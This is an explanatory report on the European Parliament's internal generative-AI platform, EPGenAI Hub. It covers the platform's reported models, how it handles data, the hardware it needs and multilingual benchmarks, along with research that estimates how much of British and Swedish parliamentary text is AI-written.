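# The European Parliament's internal AI platform, EPGenAI Hub

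## What is EPGenAI Hub, and has it been launched?

EPGenAI Hub (the Hub) is an internal platform of the European Parliament, the elected chamber of the European Union. The Parliament wants it to give members and staff approved access to generative AI, meaning software that writes text on request, so that they stop pasting parliamentary documents into ChatGPT and similar tools. In July 2026 the Parliament was testing the Hub. As of early December 2026 there is no published record of a launch.

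Most of what outsiders know about the Hub comes from one article in Politico, which covers EU politics. The Next Web summarised it on 20 July in *The European Parliament is building its own AI*. According to that summary, the Hub will offer models from three American companies, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, and one French company, Mistral. Some of the models run inside the Parliament's own systems and others on outside computers. The rollout could begin "as early as September". The headline is a little misleading, because the Parliament is building a shared platform for using companies' models, and nothing in the article suggests that it has trained one itself.

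Accounts differ slightly on who will have access. The Next Web refers to "MEPs and staff" (MEPs are the Parliament's elected members). *Evropski poslanci bodo začeli uporabljati umetno inteligenco* (2026), in the Slovenian computer magazine Monitor, lists MEPs, their assistants and professional staff. Including assistants matters because they do much of the drafting in an MEP's office. TechRadar's *‘Parliament has not been immune to AI slop’* mentions demonstrations for both MEPs and staff, so some future users had already seen the platform by July.

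### From September to December 2026

No rollout was reported in September. On 5 November, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking* that the Parliament "is building" the Hub. *Le Parlement européen met en garde contre les dérives de l'IA*, published by Le Monde Informatique the same day, also describes the tool as in development, as does *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws* (Kitson, 2026), published on 6 November. None of them gives a new rollout date.

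These three articles are weaker evidence than three independent reports would be. All cover a single event on 4 November, at which the Parliament's leaders spoke about AI in legislative work, and none attributes its sentence about the Hub's progress to a named official. Le Monde Informatique refers to Politico's July article when discussing the models, and the outlets may have repeated part of the summer's description. Still, articles about MEPs and AI would probably have mentioned a launch in September or October, and none of these did.

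On 12 November the Parliament adopted a resolution on the institutional side of AI, by 405 votes to 133 with 60 abstentions. In it, MEPs asked for European AI tools in EU institutions, but The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026) does not mention the Hub. No later report of a launch, postponement or cancellation has surfaced.

One article, dev.ua's *The European Parliament is launching its own AI platform*, does report a launch. The Ukrainian technology site says the Parliament decided to act against unauthorised AI use and "has launched its own platform", but the next sentence describes what the Hub "is expected to become". The launch claim looks like a loose rendering of the news that tests were under way, and it can't be used to date a launch.

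Although the Hub has not been launched, some testers may have worked with it for months. People outside the Parliament cannot tell from the coverage how many testers there are or whether they use it on live legislation.

### The Parliament and the path of an amendment

Voters in the 27 EU countries elect the Parliament's 720 members (MEPs) every five years. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes almost all EU laws, and the Parliament then negotiates the text with the Council, where the national governments sit. MEPs' legislative writing is therefore largely amendments to texts that others have drafted.

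Each MEP has a small team of assistants who research, write and manage the MEP's diary. The Parliament employs the assistants in Brussels, but each MEP chooses their own and directs their work. Permanent officials in the administration serve the whole Parliament regardless of party, as committee secretaries, lawyers, translators and IT specialists. The political groups also employ their own advisers. "Staff" can mean all of these people or only the officials, so it is worth checking whether a source includes the assistants.

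Suppose an MEP on the environment committee wants to shorten a deadline in a draft law. An assistant writes the change in two columns, with the Commission's wording on the left and the new wording on the right, and perhaps adds a short justification. The MEP approves it, and the office files it before the committee's cut-off date. The committee's secretariat checks the amendment's form and puts it in order with the others. A contested law can have hundreds or thousands of amendments. Translators then translate the text into the other languages the committee needs (the EU has 24 official ones).

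Serious political negotiation starts at this stage, when the rapporteur, the MEP in charge of the draft law, meets counterparts from the other political groups to merge many of the competing amendments into compromises. The committee then votes, and what it adopts goes into its report. In most cases, that report forms the basis for the Parliament's negotiations with the Council, either directly or after a vote of all MEPs.

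An office can write an amendment with little effort, but other people must spend time translating it, reading it and checking its references. Using AI for the first draft does not reduce that work, which helps to explain why the July complaints that The Next Web relays include a surge in amendments needing translation. About 2,100 people in the Parliament already used AI every day.

### Who decides about AI in the Parliament

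Several people and bodies in the Parliament have authority over AI. The President, Roberta Metsola, chairs the Parliament and represents it. The Bureau decides administrative, staffing and financial matters. It consists of the President and 14 Vice-Presidents, with five other MEPs, called Quaestors, in an advisory role. The Bureau also appoints the Secretary-General, currently Alessandro Chiocchetti, who runs the administration and reports to the Bureau. Committee chairs organise the work of their own committees and meet regularly to coordinate, but they cannot set rules for all MEPs.

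In July, several committee chairs, worried about AI-drafted amendments, asked the Secretary-General to draw up guidelines. According to The Next Web, they heard that the job might fall instead to the constitutional affairs committee. This is because a Secretary-General can instruct officials, but MEPs answer to their voters and to the Parliament's Rules of Procedure. Changing those rules takes a proposal from that committee and a vote of the full Parliament. By November, Stanciuc reports, Chiocchetti was promising to present new guidelines to the Parliament's "leadership" soon.

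The Hub is an IT service, so it falls on the administrative side of this divide. The administration can build, open and restrict it without amending the Rules of Procedure, though its existence alone does not oblige MEPs to use it. None of the July or November articles names the body that approved the project.

An early 2026 survey of European parliaments records what the European Parliament's administration said about its use of AI before the Hub became news. The survey was by COSAC, a conference of the national parliaments' EU affairs committees and a delegation of MEPs. In COSAC's *45th Bi-annual Report*, only the European Parliament and the Finnish parliament reported having both AI tools developed in-house and tools from outside suppliers. The European Parliament said its tools were for research and for drafting or summarising documents. It was one of ten respondents with a dedicated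 AI team. It reported training for staff, whereas seven other respondents had also trained their members.

From the survey's list of difficulties, the Parliament was one of eleven respondents to select a lack of tools tailored to parliamentary needs, and one of seven to select the lack of a formal AI policy or trouble adopting one. A platform like the Hub could address the lack of tailored tools, but not the policy problem. The survey's chapter on AI never mentions the Hub, so it is impossible to tell whether one of those in-house tools was an early version of it.

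### Language models, public chatbots and controlled services

The models in the Hub are language models, AI systems that produce text by predicting what comes next. To train one, a developer runs a huge amount of text through a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The program predicts the next fragment of text, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct fragment more probable. Further training makes the model follow instructions and answer questions. When someone uses the model, it calculates a probability for each possible next fragment, adds a likely one to the user's text, and repeats the calculation with the longer text.

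EU law illustrates this well because it is so formulaic. After the words "Having regard to the Treaty on the Functioning of the European", the model assigns nearly all the probability to "Union". After "Regulation (EU) 2016/", it has to produce a number. It may produce 679, which is correct for the EU's data protection law, or an equally plausible number that belongs to no law on the subject, because the calculation continues a pattern and does not in itself include checking a register of laws. A false statement that a model presents as fact in this way is called a hallucination. Many AI products now add a search step that supplies the model with real documents, which reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

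Some developers release open-weight models, whose published parameters let anyone with suitable computers download and run them. Others keep the parameters to themselves and sell access over the internet. The practical difference for the Parliament is that a local model processes the user's text on the Parliament's own infrastructure, while an external model processes it on computers elsewhere.

A public chatbot is an AI service that a person uses through an ordinary account, outside any contract with the Parliament. When a parliamentary assistant pastes a draft amendment into one, the company receives it under terms the assistant accepted. The Parliament has no say over how long the company keeps the text or whether it may train future models on it, and will probably never learn that it was shared.

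When the Parliament controls an AI service, it can choose the models, decide who may log in, keep records of use and negotiate what a supplier may do with the text, even if it does not own the machines. In June 2024 the European Parliament (2024) described an earlier project of this sort, a chatbot called S.A.S.H.A., which appears on intranet pages and answers questions, particularly about security in the Parliament. The Parliament's IT and security departments were behind the project, but a company called Sinch hosts the chatbot on its own platform. Control therefore depends on contracts and settings as much as on hardware. It does not change how the model writes, so a model can invent a regulation number on an approved platform just as it can on a public one.

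### How the story is known

The Next Web and TechRadar both credit Politico in their July coverage and repeat its details, including the figure for daily users and quotations from two MEPs, Brando Benifei and Barry Andrews. Those quotations are about AI use in the Parliament generally, not the Hub. TechRadar also describes the platform as a European Union project, but it belongs to the Parliament alone. The two articles are not independent confirmation of Politico's account, though no one has publicly denied it.

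Monitor calls the version with the reported models a beta, meaning an unfinished version for testing. The list of models may change. In the only official comment on the Hub in this coverage, the Parliament's press service said the models on offer are under review.

The November coverage is more indirect. Kitson's article on the Irish site TechCentral.ie credits another outlet, Business AM, and cites Politico, so it is at least two steps removed from the event it describes. The event itself is easier to confirm, because Le Monde Informatique links to a page about it from the Parliament's own research service. Metsola and Chiocchetti reportedly spoke there about the responsibility of MEPs and the coming guidelines. No outlet quotes either of them on the Hub.

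The November articles also differ from the July description on whether commercial tools are part of the platform. In July, ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude were described as options within the Hub. In November, Stanciuc and Kitson describe the Hub as running on the Parliament's own systems, with commercial tools still available for less sensitive work, apparently alongside it. Either the design changed over the autumn or the July description was too condensed, and the published evidence does not show which.

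The Parliament has not published what the Hub costs to develop or to run per user. It has also not released its contracts with the model companies or any intermediary cloud provider, which would show what data a supplier may keep and for how long. The final choice of models and the timetable after September are still open. No results from the test are public, including how many people took part, what they used the Hub for, and how often its answers were wrong.

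Some of this information may become public through routine disclosures. EU institutions publish notices of their larger contracts, although a purchase under an existing framework agreement may not get its own notice. Each year, MEPs on the budgetary control committee also send the Secretary-General written questions about the Parliament's spending, and the answers are made public. Answers about 2026 would normally arrive around the end of 2027.

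## How does the platform work, and which models does it offer?

The beta that MEPs and staff saw at workshops offers five named models. Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Mistral Small run on the Parliament's own infrastructure. ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet run on outside computers, and according to Monitor, the Hub reaches them through external calls, which send the user's text to those computers. The Next Web reported that users pick the model themselves, according to how sensitive the task is.

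None of the July articles gives version numbers for the five options, so the names don't show exactly which models the platform offers. Llama, GPT-OSS and Mistral Small are families of open-weight models. The smallest Llama fits on a laptop, while the largest needs a rack of specialised chips. ChatGPT is a product, and OpenAI regularly changes the models behind it. Claude Sonnet is a mid-range line, smaller and cheaper than Anthropic's Opus models. OpenAI supplies both local and external options because it publishes the parameters of GPT-OSS but not those of its stronger models.

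The Parliament used Anthropic's technology before the Hub. In *How not to deploy generative AI*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) criticised the Parliament's archive unit for trusting Anthropic's own claims about how it trains Claude.

### A request to a local model

Suppose an assistant has drafted an amendment and wants a shorter justification for it. The reports about the Hub establish only that the user picks a model and that the model runs either inside or outside the Parliament. The other steps below are based on how such platforms generally work, and the Parliament may have built some of them differently.

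1. The assistant logs in, picks Llama, pastes in the draft and types an instruction.
2. The browser encrypts the text and sends it over the network to the Hub's server, which decrypts it. The server normally records who sent the request, when, and to which model. It may also store the text, so that the assistant can come back to the conversation later.
3. The server assembles the full input for the model: standing instructions from the Parliament, earlier messages in the conversation and the new text. If the assistant has attached a long file, a search program may pick out the relevant passages and add only those, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation.
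4. The server passes the input to a second machine in the Parliament's infrastructure, which holds Llama's parameters in the memory of its graphics chips.
5. That machine splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates the answer one token at a time.
6. The answer travels back through the Hub's server to the assistant's screen.

By then, the text has been on the assistant's computer, the Hub's server, the machine running the model and any machine that stores logs or backups, all of which the Parliament controls. Processing the request doesn't train Llama or change its parameters, so the draft can't appear in a colleague's answer unless the Hub stores it and feeds it back to the model.

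Even when a model runs locally, the platform can keep copies of users' text. The European Commission runs a comparable platform, GPT@EC, which also combines local and external models. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has been trying it out. The Ombudsman's data protection record, *Use of the GPT@EC from the European Commission in the EO Office* (2025), describes how the platform handles users' text. Users identify themselves through the EU's common login. The Commission keeps logs for security and billing, and a monitoring component checks traffic to and from the models for abuse. The system encrypts prompts immediately, and the Commission keeps users' interactions for 90 days. The local models run on servers belonging to the Commission's research centre and IT department. Nobody has reported whether the Parliament made similar choices for the Hub.

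### A request to an external model

If the assistant picks ChatGPT instead, the first three steps stay the same. The Hub's server then encrypts the input again and sends it over the internet to a computer that belongs to OpenAI or to a cloud company that hosts OpenAI's models. The request usually includes a key that identifies the Parliament as the customer. The outside company won't necessarily learn which assistant sent the request, but the text may well reveal this, for instance if it includes the MEP's name.

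Encryption protects the text only in transit. These models process readable text, so the outside machine has to decrypt the draft and hold it in memory while it produces the answer. Contracts and law determine whether the company keeps a copy afterwards and who could demand to see it. The answer returns to the Hub's server, which displays it in the same window it uses for local models' answers.

According to the European Ombudsman, Microsoft and Amazon process GPT@EC's data in their European data centres, and data might be transferred outside Europe only with models that rely on Microsoft's cloud. The Ombudsman's pilot used a single model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, on that cloud. Coverage of the Hub doesn't give these details, so it isn't known whether the Parliament sends text to OpenAI and Anthropic directly or through a cloud company, or which countries the servers are in.

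An assistant who uses ChatGPT through the Hub may therefore be using the same model as someone with a personal account, but the assistant's request passes through a server that the Parliament controls.

### Are ChatGPT and Claude part of the Hub?

According to Stanciuc's November account, the Hub runs on the Parliament's own systems, and ChatGPT, Claude and Llama are commercial tools outside it. This conflicts with the July coverage, in which ChatGPT and Claude are part of the Hub and Llama is a local model.

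The July articles agree, but they share a source, so their agreement adds little evidence. TechRadar describes a platform that combines the Parliament's own infrastructure with external hosting, and dev.ua, relaying the news site Cybernews, sorts the five models into the same two groups as Monitor and The Next Web. The articles name each model and say where it runs.

The November description has weaker support. Stanciuc's article links to The Next Web's own July article for the Hub and cites no new source for the change. It omits GPT-OSS and Mistral Small. It also groups Llama with the commercial services, which is odd because Llama is the best-known open-weight family. Kitson's article gives the same description but adds no evidence.

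The November sentence most likely compresses the July list and misplaces Llama. "Runs on the Parliament's own systems" could also loosely mean that the Hub's server is in the Parliament, even when the chosen model is not. Official documents can be just as imprecise. In the GPT@EC record, the Ombudsman's office lists GPT-4o on Microsoft's cloud as the only model in the pilot, then states that use is "restricted only to in-house LLMs" (large language models).

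No published source settles whether ChatGPT is an option inside the Hub or a separate tool. This matters for oversight because every request to ChatGPT passes through the Parliament's server if it is inside the Hub, while the Parliament's control over a separate tool depends on how it set up the accounts. The July description is better supported, so the comparison of local and external models below relies on it.

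### How much memory do the local models need?

To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to keep all the model's parameters in fast memory, usually on graphics chips. The memory needed is roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. Developers commonly use two bytes per parameter, in which case a model with a billion parameters takes up two billion bytes, or 2 gigabytes (GB).

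An operator can save memory by rounding the parameters so that each fits into one byte or half a byte. This is called quantisation. It usually makes the model somewhat less accurate, and coarser rounding has a larger effect.

The table applies the formula to published models from the three families. The Parliament has not said which versions the Hub uses.

| Model | Parameters | At 2 bytes | At 1 byte | At half a byte |
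|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 24 billion | 48 GB | 24 GB | 12 GB |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | 240 GB | 120 GB | 60 GB |

The larger version of Nvidia's A100, a widely used data-centre chip, has 80 GB of memory. Without any rounding, Mistral Small fits on one such chip, while Llama 3.3 70B needs two. GPT-OSS-120B, the largest of the four models, also fits on one because OpenAI publishes it with most parameters already stored at about half a byte each. It uses only about 5 billion parameters for any given token, which makes it fast for its size, but the machine must hold all 120 billion because the next token may require different ones.

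Besides the model's parameters, the machine must hold in memory intermediate results for every token in the conversation while it generates text. For Llama 3.3 70B, at two bytes per number, these take about 0.33 megabytes per token. A document of 10,000 tokens, perhaps 15 pages of English, needs 3.3 GB. If 50 people submit such documents at the same moment, they need about 164 GB, which is more than the model itself. The Parliament has some 2,100 daily AI users, and the number working at once may affect the hardware budget more than the choice between these models.

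A large institution could meet these hardware requirements. A few well-equipped servers could run all the models in the table for a limited group of testers. Serving the whole Parliament at busy times would take more hardware, but the Parliament has not released the usage figures needed to estimate how much. The platform's models may also be newer than those in the table. NC-Bench's *Language Comprehension*, an online comparison of models, already lists a Mistral Small 4, which may need a very different amount of memory.

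### How far behind are the local models?

The most relevant recent test covers all 24 official EU languages but none of the Hub's local models. *Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 14 dialogue games in 30 languages. In one game, a model describes a word without using certain related words, and a second copy of the model tries to guess it. In another, two copies negotiate how to divide a set of items. A program checks whether the players followed the rules and how well they did. The final score, out of 100, multiplies the share of games a model completed by the quality of its play.

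The two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, each beat all seven open-weight models in every official EU language. The table shows them with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that had the best average of the seven, and Mistral Large 3, the only one from a company on the Hub's list.

| Language | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.8 | 84.4 | 65.6 | 54.6 |
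| German | 90.7 | 85.5 | 67.3 | 49.4 |
| Greek | 91.4 | 75.5 | 69.9 | 34.7 |
| Irish | 84.9 | 76.3 | 40.5 | 19.3 |
| Maltese | 92.0 | 75.6 | 45.4 | 12.3 |
| Average of all 30 | 88.8 | 78.9 | 62.6 | 40.5 |

The gap is wide in English and much wider in Irish and Maltese. Of the official languages, each of the seven open-weight models did worst in either Irish or Maltese. Hakimov and colleagues found that open-weight models tend to score higher in languages with more text on the public web. They found no such link for the two closed models, so a model won't necessarily do poorly in a language with little text online.

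These results are limited evidence about the Hub. Mistral Small 3.2 may not score lower than Mistral Large 3, even though the larger model has 675 billion parameters, about 28 times as many. Size was a poor guide to performance in the tests, where Google's Gemma 4, with 26 billion parameters, averaged 50.3 and comfortably beat Mistral Large 3. The games are also very different from legal drafting, and a model that writes good Maltese can still lose points for breaking a game's format. Hakimov and colleagues ran each language only once and had native speakers check the material in six languages, so small differences mean little, but a 30-point lead is harder to dismiss.

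The comparison is also inexact for the external models, because the Hub offers Claude Sonnet and the test used the larger Claude Opus. The scores don't cover the latest models either, such as Claude Opus 5.5, which NC-Bench's comparison already includes. The Parliament's local models are fairly old, unless it has installed newer versions. Meta released Llama 3.3 in December 2024, and Mistral Small 3.2 and GPT-OSS date from the summer of 2025.

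Wizwand's leaderboard *Multitask Language Understanding on MMLU-ProX (24 official EU languages)* lists February 2026 results for models from the Hub's local families on a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Llama 3.3 70B scored 68 and Mistral Small 3.2 scored 65.6. Llama needs almost three times the memory for a lead of 2.4 points, so Mistral Small looks like an efficient choice for a shared server. Qwen 3 30B, a Chinese open-weight model not much larger than Mistral Small, beat both with 73.1. The listed results don't include ChatGPT or Claude, so they can't be used to compare the Hub's local and external models.

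On narrower tasks, that gap can almost disappear. *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits* (2026) compared GPT-OSS-120B with GPT-4o at classifying text from privacy policies in the 24 official EU languages. It used F1 scores, which penalise both missed and wrong labels and have a maximum of 1. GPT-OSS scored between 0.904 and 0.927 depending on the language, and GPT-4o between 0.908 and 0.939. GPT-4o was an old model by 2026, but the Ombudsman's office chose it for its pilot in late 2025.

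Parliament staff also need to sort text. Stanciuc reports that at the November event, Secretary-General Chiocchetti spoke of AI helping them sort through thousands of amendments. The privacy policy result suggests that a local model might do this nearly as well as an external one, though amendments are harder to classify than privacy policies when their effect depends on the law they change.

Extra training can also improve an open-weight model's command of EU languages. In July 2026 the Commission's translation department released a version of Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B that it had trained further on the EU institutions' archive of professional translations. The department reported that its version beat the original in every language tested on EU texts, according to Slator (2026). However, Mixtral dates from 2023 and is easy to beat, and the result doesn't show how the new model compares with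 those in the Hub. The department has since published a test with more than 1,000 questions in 16 EU languages. Professional translators and translation students translated the questions without starting from AI output. The Parliament could use the test to compare the Hub's models before deciding which to keep.

### What do users give up by staying local?

For a parliamentary assistant working in English, how much is lost by using a local model depends mostly on the task. A local model should be adequate for shortening a justification or sorting documents by subject. The loss probably matters more when the model has to follow long instructions or work out how one change affects several articles of a law. In Maltese or Irish, a local model may handle even simple requests badly. Users could write in English and have the result translated, but that is awkward to ask in an institution with 24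 official languages.

Choosing a model by the sensitivity of the text makes this worse, because sensitive work is often difficult. A confidential compromise between political groups, for example, may depend on the exact wording of a dozen competing amendments. The user should keep that text on a local model, even though a stronger external model would be most useful for this kind of task. A press release about a completed vote can go to ChatGPT, although it hardly needs such a strong model.

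Users of a local model also depend on the Parliament's technicians and hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic can upgrade the models behind their services without the Parliament installing anything, but someone has to download, test and set up each new version of Llama. Answers could be slow on a busy afternoon before an amendment deadline, unless the Parliament has paid for extra chips that sit idle the rest of the week. Commercial services also often include extras such as web search, but it isn't known which of these the Hub makes available, or whether it offers its own equivalents with the local models.

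However, the Parliament pays for its own chips whether or not anyone uses them, while outside suppliers usually charge by the token. Charging by the token makes some languages more expensive than others. In tests by Hakimov and colleagues, most models needed about 1.4 tokens for an English word and about 3 for a Maltese one, so processing the same document through such a supplier costs roughly twice as much in Maltese. On a local server, the Maltese version takes up about twice as much working memory.

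A parliamentary assistant can sometimes use the stronger model without sending it sensitive text, for example by asking ChatGPT to explain a public regulation and then drafting the confidential amendment with Llama. The published descriptions leave users to judge what their questions reveal, and mention no check that would stop someone from sending a confidential draft to an external model.

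## How much AI goes into the Parliament's texts?

Nobody has published a measurement of how much of the European Parliament's legislative writing comes from AI. In July, The Next Web, citing Politico, reported that about 2,100 people, or roughly 20% of staff, use AI every day. This is the closest available figure, but it counts users, so it is only indirect evidence about the texts.

### Who are the 2,100 daily users?

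If 2,100 people are 20% of staff, "staff" very probably includes MEPs' assistants. Without the assistants, the administration and the political groups have 8,132 staff, according to euemployment.eu's *How many people work for the EU institutions?*, a page on a private website. The European Parliament's *Discharge 2024* (2026), a resolution on the institution's own spending, gives the number of accredited assistants at the end of 2024 as 2,024. The 2,100 people are 20.7% of the combined total of 10,156, but would be almost 26% if the assistants were left out.

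Adding all 720 MEPs brings the total to 10,876 and the share to 19.3%. That is still roughly 20%, so the arithmetic can't show whether the 20% figure includes MEPs.

The July articles don't explain where the figure comes from. Network records would miss people who use ChatGPT on their own phones, and a survey would depend on honest answers. It is also unclear which tools count as AI. In its answers to COSAC, the Parliament listed translation among the purposes of its AI tools, so some of the 2,100 may be translators doing their ordinary work.

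Many daily users may never work on a draft law. The JRC's *GenAI in EU public administrations* (2026), a news item from the European Commission's research centre, mentions civil servants using generative AI to draft emails, summarise reports and flag compliance issues. At the end of 2024, nearly 2,000 of the Parliament's staff worked in the departments for buildings, IT, finance and personnel, where hardly anyone writes amendments. But an assistant who uses a chatbot only before deadlines, and so isn't a daily user, could produce fifty amendments in an afternoon. The number of people who draft the Parliament's texts with AI could be well below 2,100 or above it.

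### What did the committee chairs notice?

At a meeting in July 2026, several committee chairs complained that MEPs and assistants were relying on AI for amendments and other legislative work. According to The Next Web, the signs were a surge in amendments needing translation, recognisable drafting styles and occasional references to laws that do not exist. Committee chairs are well placed to notice such signs because their secretariats handle the amendments. However, The Next Web gives no figures for these signs and does not name the committees.

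The invented references are the best evidence of the three, because someone working from the actual law would rarely produce one except by mistyping a number. But they reveal only careless AI use, since an assistant who checks the references before filing an amendment would remove any invented ones.

People recognise AI text by its style less reliably than they think. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which readers told AI text from human text with 50 to 55% accuracy, barely better than guessing. In another experiment, readers correctly labelled 67% of the human texts but only 32% of the AI ones. A chair who has read the same colleague's amendments for years may do better. But similar wording from several offices may come from lobbyists, who have sent MEPs ready-made amendments since before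 LLMs existed.

Barry Andrews, an Irish MEP from the liberal Renew group, said that some colleagues clearly use AI to draft questions, speeches and amendments. He sympathised because of the workload, but called these tasks "core democratic functions which voters elected us to perform". His remarks don't show how many colleagues do this.

The July article reported a surge in amendments, but by November Stanciuc was making the stronger claim that amendments written with AI had risen sharply. Officials could measure that rise only if they knew which amendments involved AI, and MEPs have no duty to tell them. Le Monde Informatique also describes a rise in AI-assisted amendments, but neither outlet gives a count. It reports the false references in the French conditional, which journalists use for unconfirmed claims.

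### Has the number of amendments risen?

The chairs' complaint makes it likely that the number of amendments has risen, but no official count for 2026 appears to be available to show by how much. Anyone could try to count them, because the Parliament publishes committee amendments online.

The count would have to allow for the election cycle. The Parliament's resolution on its 2024 spending describes a very high number of legislative files agreed in the last months before the June 2024 elections, followed by the work of setting up a new Parliament. Committees have few new drafts to amend at that point, and more arrive as the Commission starts its work. By July 2026 the Parliament was two years into its term, so some increase since late 2024 would have been normal even without AI. July 2021, the same point in the previous term, would be a fairer comparison.

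Counting amendments per draft law would also help, since a few controversial laws can distort the total. In 2013, long before ChatGPT, MEPs filed more than 3,000 amendments to the EU's draft data protection law.

Obstruction is another possible cause. The Italian Senate told COSAC that it saw a risk that people would misuse AI to obstruct proceedings, for instance by flooding a parliament with amendments to delay a vote. Mass-producing amendments doesn't require a language model either. In 2015 the Italian senator Roberto Calderoli used a program to produce about 82 million amendments to a constitutional reform. None of the coverage of the European Parliament suggests that MEPs are using AI to obstruct votes.

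### What did researchers find in Britain and Sweden?

Suvanto and colleagues, at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg and Edinburgh Napier University, tried to measure AI use from the texts themselves. They studied British written statements published up to 29 April 2026 and Swedish motions (proposals by members of parliament) up to 13 April 2026.

They trained a classifier for each language, a program that sorts texts into human-written and AI-written. The human texts were 1,400 older ones per country, from 2014 to 2020 in Britain and from 2014 to mid-2021 in Sweden. To produce the AI texts, they had Google's Gemini summarise each human text and then, in a new session, write a full text from the summary alone. This imitates a politician or assistant who gives a chatbot a few key points. For English, half of the AI texts came from Gemini and half from OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Because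 the AI texts covered the same subjects as the human ones, the classifier had to rely mainly on wording.

The classifier gives a weight to each word and each pair of neighbouring words. The starting weight is the word's count in the AI texts minus its count in the human texts, divided by the sum of the two counts. A word that occurs 30 times in AI texts and 10 times in human texts starts at (30 − 10) ÷ 40, or 0.5. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce mistakes. To judge a new text, the classifier adds up the weights of its words and pairs, plus a constant, and labels the text as AI-written if the total is zero or more.

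The outcome depends on more than one word. "United Kingdom" is more typical of the AI texts and "UK" of the human ones. Replacing "United Kingdom" with "UK" in one AI-written sentence about foreign policy lowered its score from 13.6 to 8.8. Swapping several other words as well lowered it to 2.9, which still counts as AI-written.

On paragraphs it had not seen before, the classifier was right 95.0% of the time in English and 97.2% in Swedish. It wrongly flagged 6.2% of the human-written English paragraphs and 4.3% of the Swedish ones. If errors were independent, a human-written English statement of ten paragraphs would have a 47% chance of at least one false alarm.

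Suvanto and colleagues therefore counted only paragraphs of at least 30 words with scores far from zero, where the classifier had been at least 98% accurate. They also ran the classifier on each whole document. The table shows the share of texts each method flagged.

| British statements | Whole text | At least one paragraph | Swedish motions | Whole text | At least one paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
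| 2021 | 0.1% | 2.4% | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 0.1% | 3.5% | 2021–22 | 0.03% | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 0.1% | 4.4% | 2022–23 | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| 2024 | 0.3% | 6.1% | 2023–24 | 1.9% | 4.1% |
| 2025 | 0.2% | 8.1% | 2024–25 | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| 2026, to April | 2.1% | 15.5% | 2025–26, to April | 6.5% | 9.4% |

The earliest figure for each country measures false alarms, because those texts are older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Whole texts produced just one false alarm per country. Suvanto and colleagues also searched the texts for the names of AI models and words such as "chatbot", and found none that disclosed AI use.

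The Swedish whole-text figures are the most convincing part of the study. They rise every year, from almost nothing to 6.5%, and the method hardly ever flagged older texts. The evidence for the British jump in 2026 is much weaker. The 4,209 British statements cover 64 months, or about 66 a month, so the four months of 2026 would include about 260, and 2.1% of those is five or six.

### How do false alarms change the estimate?

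The flagged share mixes AI texts that the classifier caught with human texts that it flagged by mistake. This formula separates them:

estimated share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

The false-positive rate is the share of human texts that the classifier flags, and the detection rate is the share of AI texts that it catches. Suvanto and colleagues do not state the detection rate, but their other results imply about 0.97 for English test paragraphs. For British statements in 2026, counting those with at least one flagged paragraph, the formula gives:

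(0.1545 − 0.0235) ÷ (0.97 − 0.0235) = 0.131 ÷ 0.9465 ≈ 0.138

So about 13.8% of the statements would contain AI-written text, rather than 15.5%. In a batch of 1,000, the classifier would correctly flag 134 of the 138 statements with AI-written text and wrongly flag 20 of the other 862, for a total of 154. The correction matters more when AI use is rare. It cuts the British figure for 2023 from 4.4% to 2.2%, so about half of the statements flagged that year were probably false alarms.

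The result depends on both rates staying constant, and they may not. The classifier already flagged 3.5% of British statements in 2022, when ChatGPT was available only in the last month, so ordinary changes in subject or style can apparently add a percentage point to the false-positive rate. If that rate is 3.5%, the 2026 estimate falls to 12.8%.

The detection rate is less certain. The 0.97 figure comes from paragraphs that Gemini and GPT-5 mini wrote unaided, and the classifier was trained on both models' writing. It may miss more text that people have edited or produced with another model. If it caught only 70% of AI-assisted statements, the estimate would be 19.4%. The true British share could easily be anywhere between 13% and 19%, and this range excludes the uncertainty from the small number of texts.

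### Do the results apply to the European Parliament?

The British figures are weak evidence about elected members, even in Britain. Written statements come largely from ministers, and civil servants usually draft them. One of the study's human-written examples reports, on the government's behalf, that the UK achieved all its objectives at a whaling conference. A sudden rise in 2026 could mean that ministries had started using AI tools.

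Suvanto and colleagues deliberately left out transcribed speeches, and their 15% figure is the share of British texts with at least one flagged paragraph. Euronews' *Politicians are letting AI write speeches and laws without telling voters* (2026) describes it less precisely, as AI text in up to 15% of parliamentary speeches in the two countries.

Swedish motions are a better parallel because members of parliament put them forward themselves, but they are still very different from amendments. Suvanto and colleagues dropped motions shorter than 2,000 characters because classifiers make more mistakes with short texts. An amendment in Brussels may change a single date, and much of its wording may come from the Commission's proposal. Often only the justification, if there is one, would give a classifier enough to work with.

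Language is a bigger obstacle. Each of the 24 official languages would need its own classifier, trained on good AI-written examples. Suvanto and colleagues tried generating texts with Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 3 but rejected both models because the quality was rather poor, particularly in Swedish. Maltese or Irish would probably be harder still. Many MEPs and assistants also write in English as a second language, and research that Suvanto and colleagues cite suggests that AI detectors are biased against such writers.

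If an MEP writes an amendment in Polish and a translator uses AI to produce the English version, a classifier might flag the English text even though the MEP never used AI. Researchers could avoid this by testing only originals, since the Parliament marks amendments with their original language.

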